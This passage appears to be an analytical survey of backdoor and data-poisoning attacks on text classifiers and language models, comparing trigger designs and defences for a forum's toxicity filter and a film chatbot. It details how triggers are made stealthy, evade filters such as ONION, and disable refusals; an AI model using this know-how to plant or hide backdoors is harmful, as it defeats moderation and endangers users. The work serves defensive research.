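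A comment's label normally depends on its words, so changing some of them should sometimes change the label. A strong trigger overrides the other words, and the prediction then stays the same whatever happens to them. STRIP tests for this unusual stability. As Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli (2022), in *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, describe it, the program makes several copies of the incoming text, perturbs each copy differently, and runs them all through the classifier. It then measures how much the predictions vary, using entropy:

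$$H=-\sum_{y}p_y\log_2 p_y$$

In a simplified version, *p*ᵧ is the share of copies that receive label *y*. If six of ten copies are labelled "toxic" and four "not toxic", the entropy is 0.97 bits. If all ten are labelled "not toxic", the entropy is 0, and the program rejects the comment as suspicious. RAP relies on the same assumption and flags texts whose predictions barely change when the text is perturbed.

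Some defences change several words in an input and reject it if the model's prediction stays stable. This suits a trigger that is a single inserted word, which usually survives the changes. It works much less well when the trigger is a style or syntax applied by rewriting the text, because changing the words also damages the trigger. A strict threshold would also reject some clean text, such as a review that praises a film in every line, because the prediction stays positive after several words change.

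In the table above, neither method lowered ASR by more than five points, and STRIP slightly raised it for the syntax trigger. You and colleagues got similar results with 1% of the data poisoned. With their Bible-style trigger, written by a large language model, ASR stayed at 95% or higher on all four datasets under either defence. Even with an inserted sentence as the trigger, ASR on film reviews changed little, from 86.1% to 85.2% with RAP and to 88.2% with STRIP. The only clear success was STRIP against a "Gen-Z" style trigger on film reviews, where it cut ASR from 96.6% to 75.9%.

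### Rewriting every text before classification

A forum can also try to destroy the trigger without first detecting it, by rewriting a copy of each comment and running the classifier on that copy. Readers still see the original, so the copy only needs to keep enough meaning to be labelled correctly.

Sagar and colleagues tested this on a toxicity classifier with a backdoor that activates only when several particular words all appear. Most of their methods changed about 30% of the words, chosen at random from those that carry meaning. Back-translation instead turned the whole comment into German and back into English. The times are for 5,000 comments.

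| Change to the text | ASR | Clean accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 82.4% | – |
| ONION | 67.8% | 68.9% | 32.0 |
| Synonyms | 27.0% | 80.2% | 0.3 |
| One letter deleted per chosen word | 34.1% | 80.4% | 0.1 |
| Words replaced by BERT's predictions | 34.8% | 81.2% | 37.5 |
| Back-translation | 43.4% | 79.9% | 141.9 |

Replacing words with random synonyms took seconds and cut ASR by 72 points, but it lowered accuracy by two points and garbled some of the copies. For example, "where you want to be" became "where you neediness to be". Back-translation produced better sentences but was slower and less effective, probably because it often left the trigger words unchanged. Replacing words with BERT's predictions had a similar weakness, because BERT sometimes predicted the word that the program had hidden.

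These methods look more effective because of the attack they were tested on. This backdoor needs all its trigger words, so changing one word disables it. If the trigger has three words and each has a 30% chance of changing, all three survive in 34% of the comments (0.7³), which is very close to the results for deleted letters and BERT's predictions. A one-word trigger would survive 70% of the time. Sagar and colleagues lowered ASR to about 10% by changing more words, and they report no significant loss of accuracy, but they tested only this one attack.

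A rewriting defence also raises no alarm. The forum blocks some triggered comments without learning that its classifier has a backdoor.

Defending against syntax and style triggers would require changing the form of the whole sentence, which noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews in *Hidden Killer*.

### Making the backdoor harder to learn

A developer who controls training can interfere with a backdoor while the model is learning it. Shen and colleagues' defence, Trigger Breaker, does this by combining two simple operations on the training data, without inspecting individual predictions.

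1. *Mixing.* The model converts two training texts into vectors, **v**₁ and **v**₂, and learns from their average, 0.5**v**₁ + 0.5**v**₂. It averages the labels too, so a positive and a negative review give a blend that is half positive and half negative.
2. *Shuffling.* The program puts the words of each text into random order and trains the model on the result.

Mixing weakens the link between a complete trigger and the target label, and shuffling destroys sentence structure. For BERT with a syntax trigger, the difference in attack success rate between the poisoned and clean models (ASRD) fell.

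| Dataset | ASRD without the defence | ASRD with Trigger Breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 72.7 points | 17.7 points |
| Offensive posts | 95.4 points | 23.1 points |
| News topics | 88.1 points | 27.7 points |

Either operation alone reduced the gap on film reviews to about 22 points. Clean accuracy stayed within a point of what *Hidden Killer* reported for the same attack without a defence.

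Shen and colleagues' comparison can't support their conclusion that Trigger Breaker far outperforms ONION. All six of their figures for ONION against the syntax trigger equal the undefended gaps to two decimals, so either ONION had no effect or the table repeats the wrong numbers. Many attacks can also succeed even when the ASRD is small. If the clean model still gave the attacker's label to 25.5% of the film reviews, a gap of 17.7 points would mean an ASR of about 43%.

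Trigger Breaker assumes that the trigger lies in the arrangement of the words. Shuffling the words would leave an inserted trigger word in the text, still paired with its false label. Shen and colleagues tested the defence only on syntax and style triggers.

*Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses Fourier analysis to explain why models learn a backdoor faster than the real task. The analysis splits the relation between a model's inputs and outputs into a smooth, low-frequency part and a finely varying, high-frequency part. Neural networks tend to learn the smooth part first. In a BERT model trained on film reviews with inserted triggers, the backdoor was almost entirely low-frequency, while the ability to judge ordinary reviews gradually gained more high-frequency content.

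Their defence, MuScleLoRA, tries to remove the backdoor's head start. It freezes the original model and trains only a small set of added weights, which leaves less spare capacity for learning exceptions. It rescales part of these weights so that the real task becomes easier to learn early. It also corrects the direction of each training step with a few dozen examples that the developer has checked by hand. If *g* is the step that the untrusted data suggests and *g*_c the step that the checked examples suggest, the corrected step is

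$$g_a=\frac{|g\cdot g_c|}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c$$

Each corrected step always points in the direction of the checked examples, even when the untrusted data points the opposite way. Training begins with these corrected steps and gradually mixes the original ones back in, because a few dozen checked examples are too few to teach the whole task. Wu and colleagues report average success rates below 15% across several attacks. A later comparison, described below, found two cases in which the method failed almost completely.

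### Retraining with corrective examples

REACT, the defence that You and colleagues tested against their own attack, begins once someone has collected several misclassified texts and recognised what they have in common. The developer then writes new examples with the same trigger and the correct label, adds them to the training data and retrains the classifier. If abuse in biblical English has been getting past a forum's filter, the new examples are abusive comments in biblical English labelled "toxic". The training data then contains the style under both labels, so the style no longer predicts "not toxic".

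You et al. poisoned 1% of the data and added eight corrective examples for every ten poisoned ones, or about 55 for the film reviews. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after retraining. HSOL and ToxiGen are datasets for detecting abuse.

| Trigger | Film reviews | HSOL | ToxiGen | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 86.1% → 22.1% | 99.3% → 17.8% | 89.8% → 49.1% | 100% → 15.0% |
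| Syntax | 51.8% → 36.6% | 93.6% → 53.2% | 99.2% → 70.6% | 99.9% → 45.5% |
| Bible style, large language model | 96.7% → 50.7% | 99.9% → 4.8% | 99.0% → 25.8% | 99.9% → 37.7% |

Clean accuracy did not noticeably fall. The effect is large but uneven. You et al. do not report how often a clean model would make the same mistakes, so some of the remaining attack success rate may be unrelated to the backdoor.

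The paper that introduced REACT reports that it outperformed every other defence, but the paper's own results contain exceptions. CUBE, which removes training texts whose internal representation in the model is unusual, cut the success rate of the Bible-style trigger on AG News to 17.6%, compared with 37.7% for REACT. This is surprising because CUBE had no effect on three clean-label attacks in tests by Gupta and colleagues, who suggested that poisoned texts have unusual representations only when their labels are false. The AG News result suggests that a strong enough style can also make correctly labelled texts stand out. Some of the comparison figures for HSOL are unreliable, because the syntax results for all five rival defences are identical to those for film reviews.

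REACT's main weakness is that someone must first notice the attack. An attacker who uses the trigger sparingly may never supply enough examples for retraining. But after a successful retraining, the attacker can't switch to another style without getting new poisoned samples into the training data, unless they planted a second backdoor in advance.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who could work out the trigger from the poisoned model and its training data could begin the same kind of retraining before any attack. For images, a program can start with random noise and adjust it in tiny steps until it finds a pattern that makes the model give the target label. Words can't be adjusted in tiny steps, so *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model, Llama 3.3, to propose triggers.

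1. They train a classifier on the suspect data and record how much its confidence in each text changes early in training. Because models learn poisoned samples quickly, these should change most. The commonest label among the top 5% becomes the suspected target label.
2. Llama looks through the texts with that label and describes a pattern that might be the trigger.
3. Llama adds the pattern to texts with other labels, and the classifier's response shows how close they come to receiving the target label. Llama revises its description and tries again.
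4. They add the reconstructed trigger to the whole training set, leave the labels as they are and retrain. The trigger now occurs with every label and stops being informative.

In their worked case, Llama recovered an inserted word in three rounds, using about 3,600 tokens of text in total.

The main experiment used BERT with 20% of the data poisoned. The table shows the average ASR for each type of trigger, calculated from the individual results on film reviews, HSOL and AG News.

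| Trigger | No defence | ONION | RAP | MuScleLoRA | BadLLM-TG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 92.8% | 11.6% | 64.3% | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Inserted sentence | 99.7% | 87.5% | 92.8% | 48.8% | 4.9% |
| Bible style | 85.1% | 81.5% | 80.7% | 19.5% | 18.7% |
| Syntax | 95.5% | 93.8% | 97.4% | 42.9% | 19.0% |

BadLLM-TG was the only one of these defences that worked reasonably well against all four triggers, although it was not the best against inserted words. MuScleLoRA's averages obscure its two failures on AG News, where the ASR was still 99.96% for the inserted sentence and 97.3% for the syntax trigger.

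Across all twelve cases, BadLLM-TG reduced average ASR from 93.3% to 14.3%, a fall of 79 points, although the abstract gives the reduction as 76.2%. The paper lists RAP's average as 88.3%, but RAP's individual results average 83.8%. On HSOL, three separately retrained models have the same clean accuracy, 89.54%, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The worst result was for the syntax trigger on film reviews, where the repair lowered ASR to 14.4% but also lowered clean accuracy from 90.6% to 70.3%. A vague description of a syntax trigger may lead Llama to rewrite the reviews so heavily that their labels no longer fit, and the classifier then learns from mislabelled examples. This is why the feedback in the third step matters. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the syntax trigger's ASR on HSOL rose by 71 points and clean accuracy dropped by 37.

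The method assumes that the poisoned samples are easy to learn and that a language model can describe their common feature. At 20% poisoning, more than a quarter of the reviews labelled "positive" carry the trigger. In a clean-label attack on 1% of the data, only about 2% would, leaving far fewer examples from which Llama could identify the trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested poisoning rates between 10% and 40%, but did not test an attacker who knew how the defence works.

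### Comparing decisions with explanations

When a general-purpose language model does the moderating, it can give a reason for each decision. In August 2026, Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested whether the reasons become odd when a backdoor determines the label. Their defence, Groundedness Drift, asks the model for a label and a one-sentence summary, then measures how much of the summary comes from the text:

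$$D(x)=1-\max\{G_{\text{lex}},\,G_{\text{tfidf}}\}$$

*G*_lex is the share of meaningful words in the summary that also occur in the text. *G*_tfidf compares the summary with each clause of the text and gives more weight to rarer words.

Given the film review "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat," a normal model might answer "negative" and explain that the plot drags and the jokes are flat. Every meaningful word in that explanation occurs in the review, so *D* is 0. With a trigger present, a backdoored model might answer "positive" and describe "a charming comedy with a lively plot". Only one of the four meaningful words in that description, "plot", occurs in the review, so *G*_lex is 0.25 and *D* may be as high as 0.75.

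The defender sets the threshold by running 256 ordinary texts through the model and noting which scores are normal for each label. A new text with an unusually high score goes to review. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have access to the model's weights.

Liu and Zou tested two language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on five datasets. They used four kinds of inserted trigger and poisoned 10% of the data. In 39 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, fewer than 10% of triggered texts passed the check and received the attacker's label; in the remaining combination, 50% did. The check held back at most 3.7% of clean texts. Sampling five summaries instead of one improved detection on the longer news items but took five times as much computation.

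The rival methods did far worse. ONION, set to flag 5% of clean texts, missed 68% to 98% of the attacks on toxic-comment data with one of the models. The comparison is less informative for BBCaL, which alters a text and checks whether its label stays the same. Liu and Zou scored each detector on how well it ranks triggered texts above clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On news items with the same model, BBCaL scored between 0.08 and 0.27. Scores that low mean it separated the two groups but ranked them the wrong way round, so a reversed version might have worked well. BBCaL also gave many texts the same score, and the strict cut-off often left it flagging no clean texts at all.

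Even a low false alarm rate creates work for reviewers. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments a day, 20 of them triggered. With a false alarm rate of 3.7%, the audit would hold back about 369 ordinary comments and nearly all of the triggered ones, so about one in 20 held comments would be an attack. A human reviewer could sort these fairly quickly, since clear abuse labelled "not toxic" is easy to recognise. Liu and Zou warn against using the audit to block comments automatically, which would also remove the 369 ordinary ones.

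The forum would also face a different attack from the one in the toxicity experiment, where the backdoor made the model call comments toxic. The forum's attacker wants the model to label toxic comments as non-toxic. The experiments also did not include syntax or style triggers. BERT-style classifiers give no explanations to check.

Liu and Zou tested an adaptive attacker. They trained one of the models on news items to give both the false label and a summary that draws on the text. With the threshold set to hold back 10% of clean texts, 69% to 92% of triggered texts got through.

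Texts that pass the first check then go through a second. The model must quote its evidence word for word, and the same model then classifies the quotes alone, the text without the quotes, and separate parts of the text. If a news item about football is labelled "science" but its title and most of its sentences are labelled "sports", something is probably wrong. The second check lowered the share of attacks that got through to between 46% and 63% at the same false alarm rate. Even with 20% false alarms, 43% to 51% still got through. An ordinary text needed nine or ten model calls on average, compared with one for the simple audit.

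The second check relies on the compromised model to verify its own evidence, and a genuine quotation may contain the trigger. Liu and Zou suggest using an independent model instead, which would cost more. They also recommend letting people appeal when the system holds back their comments, and limiting access to the audit's scores, because an attacker who can see the scores could adjust explanations until they pass.

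## Why the three requirements conflict

No defence described so far stops every trigger, but each trigger fails against at least one defence. One reason is that improving a trigger on one of the three requirements usually makes it worse on another.

### Meaning against abnormality

Inserting a trigger into an insulting text leaves the insult intact, but the added words may look out of place. Rewriting the text makes the trigger blend in better but changes the words that make it insulting.

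*CL-Attack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a short product review, "Love it. Going to order another one." Inserting "Less is more" between the two sentences keeps all the content, but the proverb is out of place. A Bible-style rewrite produced "Love it. My soul is full of love, and I love it", which drops the plan to buy another. A syntax trigger that needed a pronoun as its subject did not work because neither sentence has a subject.

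The conflict is worst in short texts. A long comment can include an extra sentence without looking odd, and a rewrite can drop a detail and still keep the main point, but dropping any detail from a four-word insult changes what it means.

Zheng and colleagues use a fixed sequence of languages as their trigger. They translate part of the text, so the second sentence of the review might appear in Chinese. In their comparison, their method meets every criterion, fixed words and sentences meet all but stealth, and syntax and style meet only stealth. But their method's success depends on the audience. Mixed languages are normal on a multilingual site, but on an English-language forum a Chinese sentence stands out, and most readers would not understand half of the insult.

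### Meaning against filters

The independent second classifier described earlier has no backdoor and blocks 90% of abusive comments. Hiding the trigger better would not get those comments past it.

If the attacker submits 1,000 comments, the backdoored classifier passes 950 and the independent classifier passes 100. Between 50 and 100 comments pass both, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Even if no person or program could notice the trigger and its ASR were 100%, only 100 comments would be published.

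The attacker has three ways to raise that number, and each has a drawback.

- Softening the abuse gets more comments past the independent classifier, but the harmful meaning goes with it.
- Confusing the independent classifier with unusual wording is an ordinary adversarial attack. If it works, the attacker may not need a backdoor.
- Choosing insults that classifiers tend to miss, such as sarcasm, also makes the backdoor less useful. If a clean version of the main classifier would have missed 60 of the 100 comments anyway, the backdoor accounts for at most 40 publications.

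Shen and colleagues' control experiment suggests that 90% is a realistic figure for some triggers, since their clean BERT passed fewer than one in ten offensive posts with an inserted word or a syntax trigger. Style triggers seem to be an exception, because clean models of three types accepted 88% to 91% of hate-speech posts rewritten in four styles. Shen and colleagues do not report how many of those rewrites were no longer hateful and how many were still hateful but confused the models.

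### Abnormality against reliable activation

A trigger made of common words looks natural, but other people may use those words and activate the backdoor by accident. Rare words avoid this problem. Zhou and colleagues found that rare nonsense words had the highest attack success rate of the triggers they compared, which they attribute to the classifier recognising such conspicuous words immediately. But being conspicuous also makes these triggers easier to find, including by content filters.

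Suppose the forum receives 10,000 comments a day, of which 2,000 are abusive. If the trigger is a word that appears in 2% of comments, about 40 abusive comments a day will get through by accident. If an attacker sends 20 more, only a third of the comments that the trigger lets through will be the attacker's, and moderators will have 60 examples a day that all contain the same word. If the word appears in one comment in 100,000, an abusive comment will get through by accident only about once every 50 days, but the word is so unusual that ONION or a word count may find it.

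One compromise is to require several common words together. Zhang's *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* tested triggers meant to activate only when a comment contains two chosen words. At first the models often reacted to one word alone, probably because every poisoned sample contained both, so either was enough to predict the label. Adding correctly labelled training texts that contained only one of the words fixed this.

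The table shows how often the models correctly classified Wikipedia comments with just one trigger word. XLNet is a language model similar in size to BERT.

| Model | Trigger words | Accuracy without the extra texts | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Noun and verb | 57% | 94% |
| BERT | Noun and adjective | 56% | 94% |
| XLNet | Noun and verb | 20% | 98% |
| XLNet | Noun and adjective | 23% | 99% |

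In these tests, the victim trained only a small classifier on top of the downloaded model. When the victim retrained the whole model, accuracy without the extra texts was still only 27% to 67%. The extra texts reduced the attack's success rate only slightly. For BERT, the success rate at making toxic comments look harmless was 98.5% with a single noun and 96.8% with a noun and a verb.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured false triggering on 5,000 ordinary requests to three language models. One-word triggers activated on 0.8% to 1.2% of the requests, two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%, and five-word triggers on about 0.1%. The attack success rate stayed above 94% and rose with the number of trigger words. If two words each occurred independently in 1% of texts, both would appear in only 0.01%, a hundredfold drop. The measured drop from one word to two was about fourfold, perhaps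 because related words tend to occur together or because the models still sometimes reacted to one word alone.

Longer combinations are also more fragile. In Sagar and colleagues' tests, where every trigger word had to be present, replacing random words with synonyms of the same part of speech cut ASR to 23%. ONION, which searches for odd words, was a much less effective defense, which they attribute to the trigger words not being rare. Requiring several common words made the trigger harder to find this way, but it also meant that changing any one of them could break it.

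### When a dialect is the trigger

A dialect can set off a backdoor whenever its speakers write, rather than only occasionally as an ordinary word does. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used African American Vernacular English (AAVE) as the trigger. They fine-tuned two Llama models, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on ordinary instructions mixed with AAVE prompts paired with toxic or stereotyped answers.

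The models then received prompts in AAVE and the same prompts in Standard American English. An automatic classifier scored their answers for toxicity, with higher scores meaning more toxic.

| Poisoned / clean examples | 1B, AAVE | 1B, Standard | 3B, AAVE | 3B, Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 4 / about 4,000 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 40 / about 4,000 | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
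| 200 / about 4,000 | 23.84 | 11.5 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 50 / 15,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 100 / 15,000 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 200 / 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

Answers to AAVE were more toxic than answers to Standard American English in every row, even before poisoning, and the gap was sometimes very large. The scores do not rise steadily with the amount of poison. With 200 poisoned examples in the larger dataset, the smaller model scored 66.1 and the larger one 2.43, below its unpoisoned score. The 3B model had the higher AAVE score in only three of the six poisoned settings, although Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. They also describe Standard American English as largely unaffected, but the smaller model's score for it rose from 0.30 to 11.5 in one setting.

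Harm to AAVE speakers is an inference, because ChatGPT wrote the AAVE prompts used for poisoning and the study did not observe real users. The inference is plausible because speakers can avoid the trigger only by writing differently. On the forum, a target label of "toxic" would make the classifier hide harmless comments in the dialect, while "not toxic" would let through abuse in the dialect, including abuse aimed at other speakers.

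Clean accuracy might not reveal either problem. If 2% of the test comments are in the dialect and the model gets all of them wrong, overall accuracy would fall by at most two points, while accuracy on the dialect would be zero. This is a good reason to report results separately for each group, as Abbas and colleagues' call for dialect-sensitive evaluation implies.

A toxicity filter on the model's answers might also miss part of the harm. GPT-4o found stereotypes in 32% to 50% of the answers it reviewed from poisoned Qwen and Mistral models, including in several settings where Qwen's toxicity score was below 1. These results have no baseline from unpoisoned models, so they don't show how much of the stereotyping the poisoning caused.

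### A limit on hiding

The conflict between hiding a trigger and making it work can be stated mathematically. Let *P* be the distribution of ordinary toxic comments and *Q* the distribution of toxic comments that carry the trigger. A test is any rule, applied by a person or a program, that flags some texts. If a test flags the set of texts *A*, its detection rate is *Q*(*A*) and its false alarm rate is *P*(*A*).

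The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference that any such set can produce:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A |Q(A)-P(A)|$$

It follows that for every test

$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false alarm rate}\le d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

At a distance of 0, the two kinds of comment are statistically identical, so no test can tell them apart better than guessing, while at a distance of 1 some test can tell them apart perfectly.

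The backdoored classifier is itself a test, because it "flags" a toxic comment by calling it "not toxic". Its detection rate is the ASR, and its false alarm rate is the share of untriggered toxic comments that it passes. With an ASR of 95% and 2% false triggering, the distance is at least

$$0.95-0.02=0.93$$

The 2% must include every untriggered toxic comment that gets through, whatever the reason. In the opening example, the forum's classifier missed 22 of 200 toxic comments (11%), so its ASR of 95% implies a distance of at least 0.84. Both distributions must also contain the same class of text, because otherwise a test could score well by separating rude comments from polite ones without detecting a trigger.

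The formula also limits the attacker. If triggered and ordinary abuse were only 0.1 apart, no classifier could let triggered abuse through at a rate more than ten percentage points above that for ordinary abuse. A reliable trigger therefore always leaves a large statistical difference between the two, even if each text reads naturally. An attacker can hide the trigger only from defenders who do not know what to look for. This is an inference from standard definitions, not an experimental finding.

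The formula guarantees that a good test exists, but not that a defender can find it or use it without much effort. The forum cannot use its own classifier as the detector, because "not toxic" is also the right answer for harmless comments. It could flag comments that the backdoored classifier passes and the independent one blocks. With 20 triggered comments a day, this would catch about 17. It would also flag about 198 ordinary abusive comments, because the forum's classifier misses 11% of the 2,000 posted each day and the independent one blocks 90% of those. If the independent classifier wrongly blocks 5% of the 8,000 harmless comments, the forum would also have to review up to 400 of those.

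### A backdoored model as a detector

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a closely related result. If an attacker teaches a model the trigger through the labels of poisoned examples, the trained model is also a classifier for that trigger, because anyone can give it a text and see whether the backdoor activates. If the backdoor fails to activate on a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and activates on a share ε₀ of the others, this classifier's error rate is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker could repeat the training and get an equally good detector.

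Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 triggered examples. The backdoor made a model reply with a fixed hostile phrase. A separate detector, built from the same starting model, learned to detect the trigger in an input. In the table, the minimum distance is the attack success rate (ASR) minus the false triggering rate.

| Trigger | ASR | False triggering | Minimum distance | Detector accuracy |
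|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 84% | 12% | 0.72 | 84% |
| Style | 76% | 18% | 0.58 | 80% |
| Word changes (BITE) | 89% | 9% | 0.80 | 88% |

Half the test texts contained the trigger, so a detector with 80% accuracy has a detection rate 60 percentage points above its false alarm rate. For the style trigger, the detector therefore distinguished triggered texts from clean ones slightly better than the backdoored models did.

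These false triggering rates would expose the attack quickly, because a model that answered one ordinary request in eight with a hostile phrase would alarm its users. False triggering is harder to see in a sentiment classifier, because a backdoor that forces the label "positive" still gives the right answer when a favourable review accidentally triggers it.

Kaneko assumes that the defender can inspect the model and already has labelled examples of the trigger. The forum has no such examples when an attack begins. In another experiment, Kaneko used a program to search a backdoored model for likely trigger words, then labelled texts by whether they activated the backdoor. Each trigger consisted of one to ten strings that all had to appear. With these labels, the detector reached 95% accuracy on triggers of up to eight strings. With nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples,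 and with ten, most did. Requiring a combination of words therefore reduces false triggering and makes the trigger harder to reconstruct, but the attacker needs more poisoned examples to teach the model the combination.

### Planted triggers and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. This conclusion seems to contradict the limit.

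In an experiment with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained classifier was then more likely to label other pictures "cat" when they added a hat. Adding a tennis ball had a similar effect without any tampering with the training data, because the model had already learned to react to tennis balls from the original "tennis ball" pictures.

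Both conclusions can be true. A program that detects hats can separate pictures with hats from those without, as the limit requires, but it cannot determine whether an attacker put the hats in the training data. Similarly, the word "thanks" occurs mostly in polite comments on the forum, so a classifier may learn to treat it as a sign that a comment is harmless. Someone could exploit that by adding "thanks" to an insult, and a word count would not show whether anyone had planted the association.

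Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on some assumption an attacker can try to break. A defence that expects poisoned data to harm clean accuracy, for example, can miss a clean-label attack. Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. For a feature φ, let *g*_φ(*k*) be the model's average output on examples with that feature when exactly *k* training examples contain it. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

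$$s_\varphi(k)=g_\varphi(k+1)-g_\varphi(k)$$

They illustrated this by training 100,000 models on random halves of an image dataset in which 1% of the pictures had a small red square. Their detection method uses an approximation that needs less computation. They defend the assumption by arguing that any feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to single out the weaker one.

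An attacker can evade this method with a weaker trigger, but each poisoned example then changes the model less. The attacker has to accept a lower attack success rate (ASR) or add more poisoned data, which gives reviewers more to find. The experiments used images, so they do not show how well the assumption holds for text.

### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in the model, but it leaves open whether a defender can recognise a triggered input.

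One construction uses digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and can be checked by anyone with the matching public key. The attacker adds this check to a classifier, so that any input containing a message and its valid signature activates the backdoor. Without the secret key, no efficient program can find an input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as does most modern cryptography.

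This construction is consistent with the limit. A valid signature almost never appears by chance, so the distance between triggered and ordinary inputs is practically 1, and anyone with the public key can immediately recognise a triggered input. The backdoor stays hidden from people who can only query the model, but someone who reads its code may find the signature check.

A stronger result holds even against defenders who can see the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proofs apply to two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, not to transformers such as BERT. They also assume that certain problems about lattices or sparse patterns in data are hard to solve. In the lattice-based version, the trigger is a fixed quantity added to the input, so anyone who sees one triggered input can activate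 the backdoor on others.

Goldwasser and colleagues also do not require a sentence to keep its meaning. In their example, an attacker changes the last digits of the amount requested in a bank loan application. A short comment has few details that can be changed unnoticed to encode a signature, which is typically hundreds of bits long.

Both constructions require the attacker to build the model or control its training. Kaneko tested whether someone who only poisons the data could plant a similar secret rule. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. When the trigger depended on one number in a secret position, the backdoored models recognised it in new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's detectors reached 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The backdoored models had memorised most of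 their training examples without learning the rule. In this test, making the rule too hard for the detectors to learn also prevented the attacker from planting it.

### Trigger kinds compared

The table compares the main kinds of trigger on the three requirements and on false triggering. The entries are judgements based on the experiments described so far, and longer texts or better rewriting tools could change them. The column on filters and defences leaves out the independent classifier, which can block recognisable abuse regardless of the trigger.

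| Trigger | Harmful meaning | Visible abnormality | Filters and defences | False triggering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike or invisible characters | Intact for readers | Readers miss it, but character checks find it | Normalisation removes most of it | Rare |
| Rare inserted word | Intact | Obvious | ONION often deletes it | Rare |
| Common inserted word | Intact | Often out of place | ONION often deletes it | Frequent |
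| Word combination | Intact | Each word is ordinary | Changing one word can disable it | Frequent without extra training texts |
| Fixed inserted sentence | Mostly intact | Readers notice it, but ONION often misses it | Retraining with corrective examples weakens it | Depends on how common the sentence is |
| Synonym choice | Often distorted | Some words do not fit | Banning single words has little effect | Little evidence |
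| Syntax | Often lost in short texts | No odd word, but stilted sentences | Evades ONION; shuffling words in training weakens it | 12% in Kaneko's test |
| Style | Tone changes, and sometimes content | Depends on the style | Evades ONION; corrective retraining weakens it | 18% in Kaneko's test |
| Dialect | Little evidence | Ordinary speech | Little evidence | Any speaker may set it off |
| Mixed languages | Intact for readers of every language used | Depends on the forum | Translation into one language weakens it | Multilingual writers may set it off |

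## Triggers for models that generate text

A classifier picks one of a few labels, but a chatbot can answer with any text. Suppose the forum adds a chatbot that answers members' questions about films. An attacker can now do harm without posting any abuse, because the chatbot can give a harmful answer to a member's harmless question, such as a false claim about a director or a link to a fraudulent website.

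The trigger therefore has to preserve the user's request, though how closely depends on the backdoor. If the model gives the same sentence whenever the trigger appears, the rest of the question hardly matters. Other backdoors switch off a chatbot's trained refusals. The model still refuses harmful requests without the trigger but complies with those that contain it, so the attacker needs the details of the request to survive. As with classifiers, an answer is not evidence of a backdoor if rewriting has made the request harmless.

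Filters can check both the request and the answer, but hiding the trigger only helps evade the check on the request. An independent toxicity classifier will still block most insults in the answer, so the attacker may choose a non-toxic output, such as a biased film recommendation.

Successful attacks are also harder to count. A program can search answers for a fixed target sentence, but open-ended answers need a judge. For backdoors that switch off refusals, researchers often search for refusal phrases and count every answer without one as a success, even if the answer is useless.

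Style triggers also work in large language models, as Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, report.

### Who supplies the trigger

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes triggers that the attacker supplies from triggers that ordinary users type unknowingly. An attacker who supplies the trigger usually picks something rare so that it isn't set off by accident. This attacker may want to embarrass the company that runs the model, or to make an agent (a model that can act on a computer) carry out a harmful command.

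For a user-supplied trigger, the attacker picks words that the intended victims will type anyway. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a politician's name makes the model write hostile text about him. On the forum, the trigger could be a film studio's name, and the backdoor could make the chatbot praise that studio's films.

A studio's name needs no disguise as a trigger, because members' questions about the studio naturally contain it. A filter that inspects those questions finds nothing suspicious. The trigger is meant to be activated by ordinary text, so the name must be common enough to reach people. If 2% of 10,000 daily questions mention the studio, the chatbot gives 200 biased answers a day, while a nonsense word would produce none.

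A common trigger also makes the attack easier to detect. Anyone who tests the chatbot with questions about the studio will activate the backdoor, and members may notice that the praise never varies. The poisoned samples must still look normal in the training data, where a program could count how often the studio's name appears with praise.

### Which triggers the defences cover

Defences built for classifiers often do badly on models that generate text. On a Llama model, Wang and colleagues found that ONION detected an average of only 4% to 20% of triggered inputs, depending on the dataset. Four defences from 2025 and 2026 designed for such models differ in the triggers they were tested on and in what the defender must know or assume about the attack.

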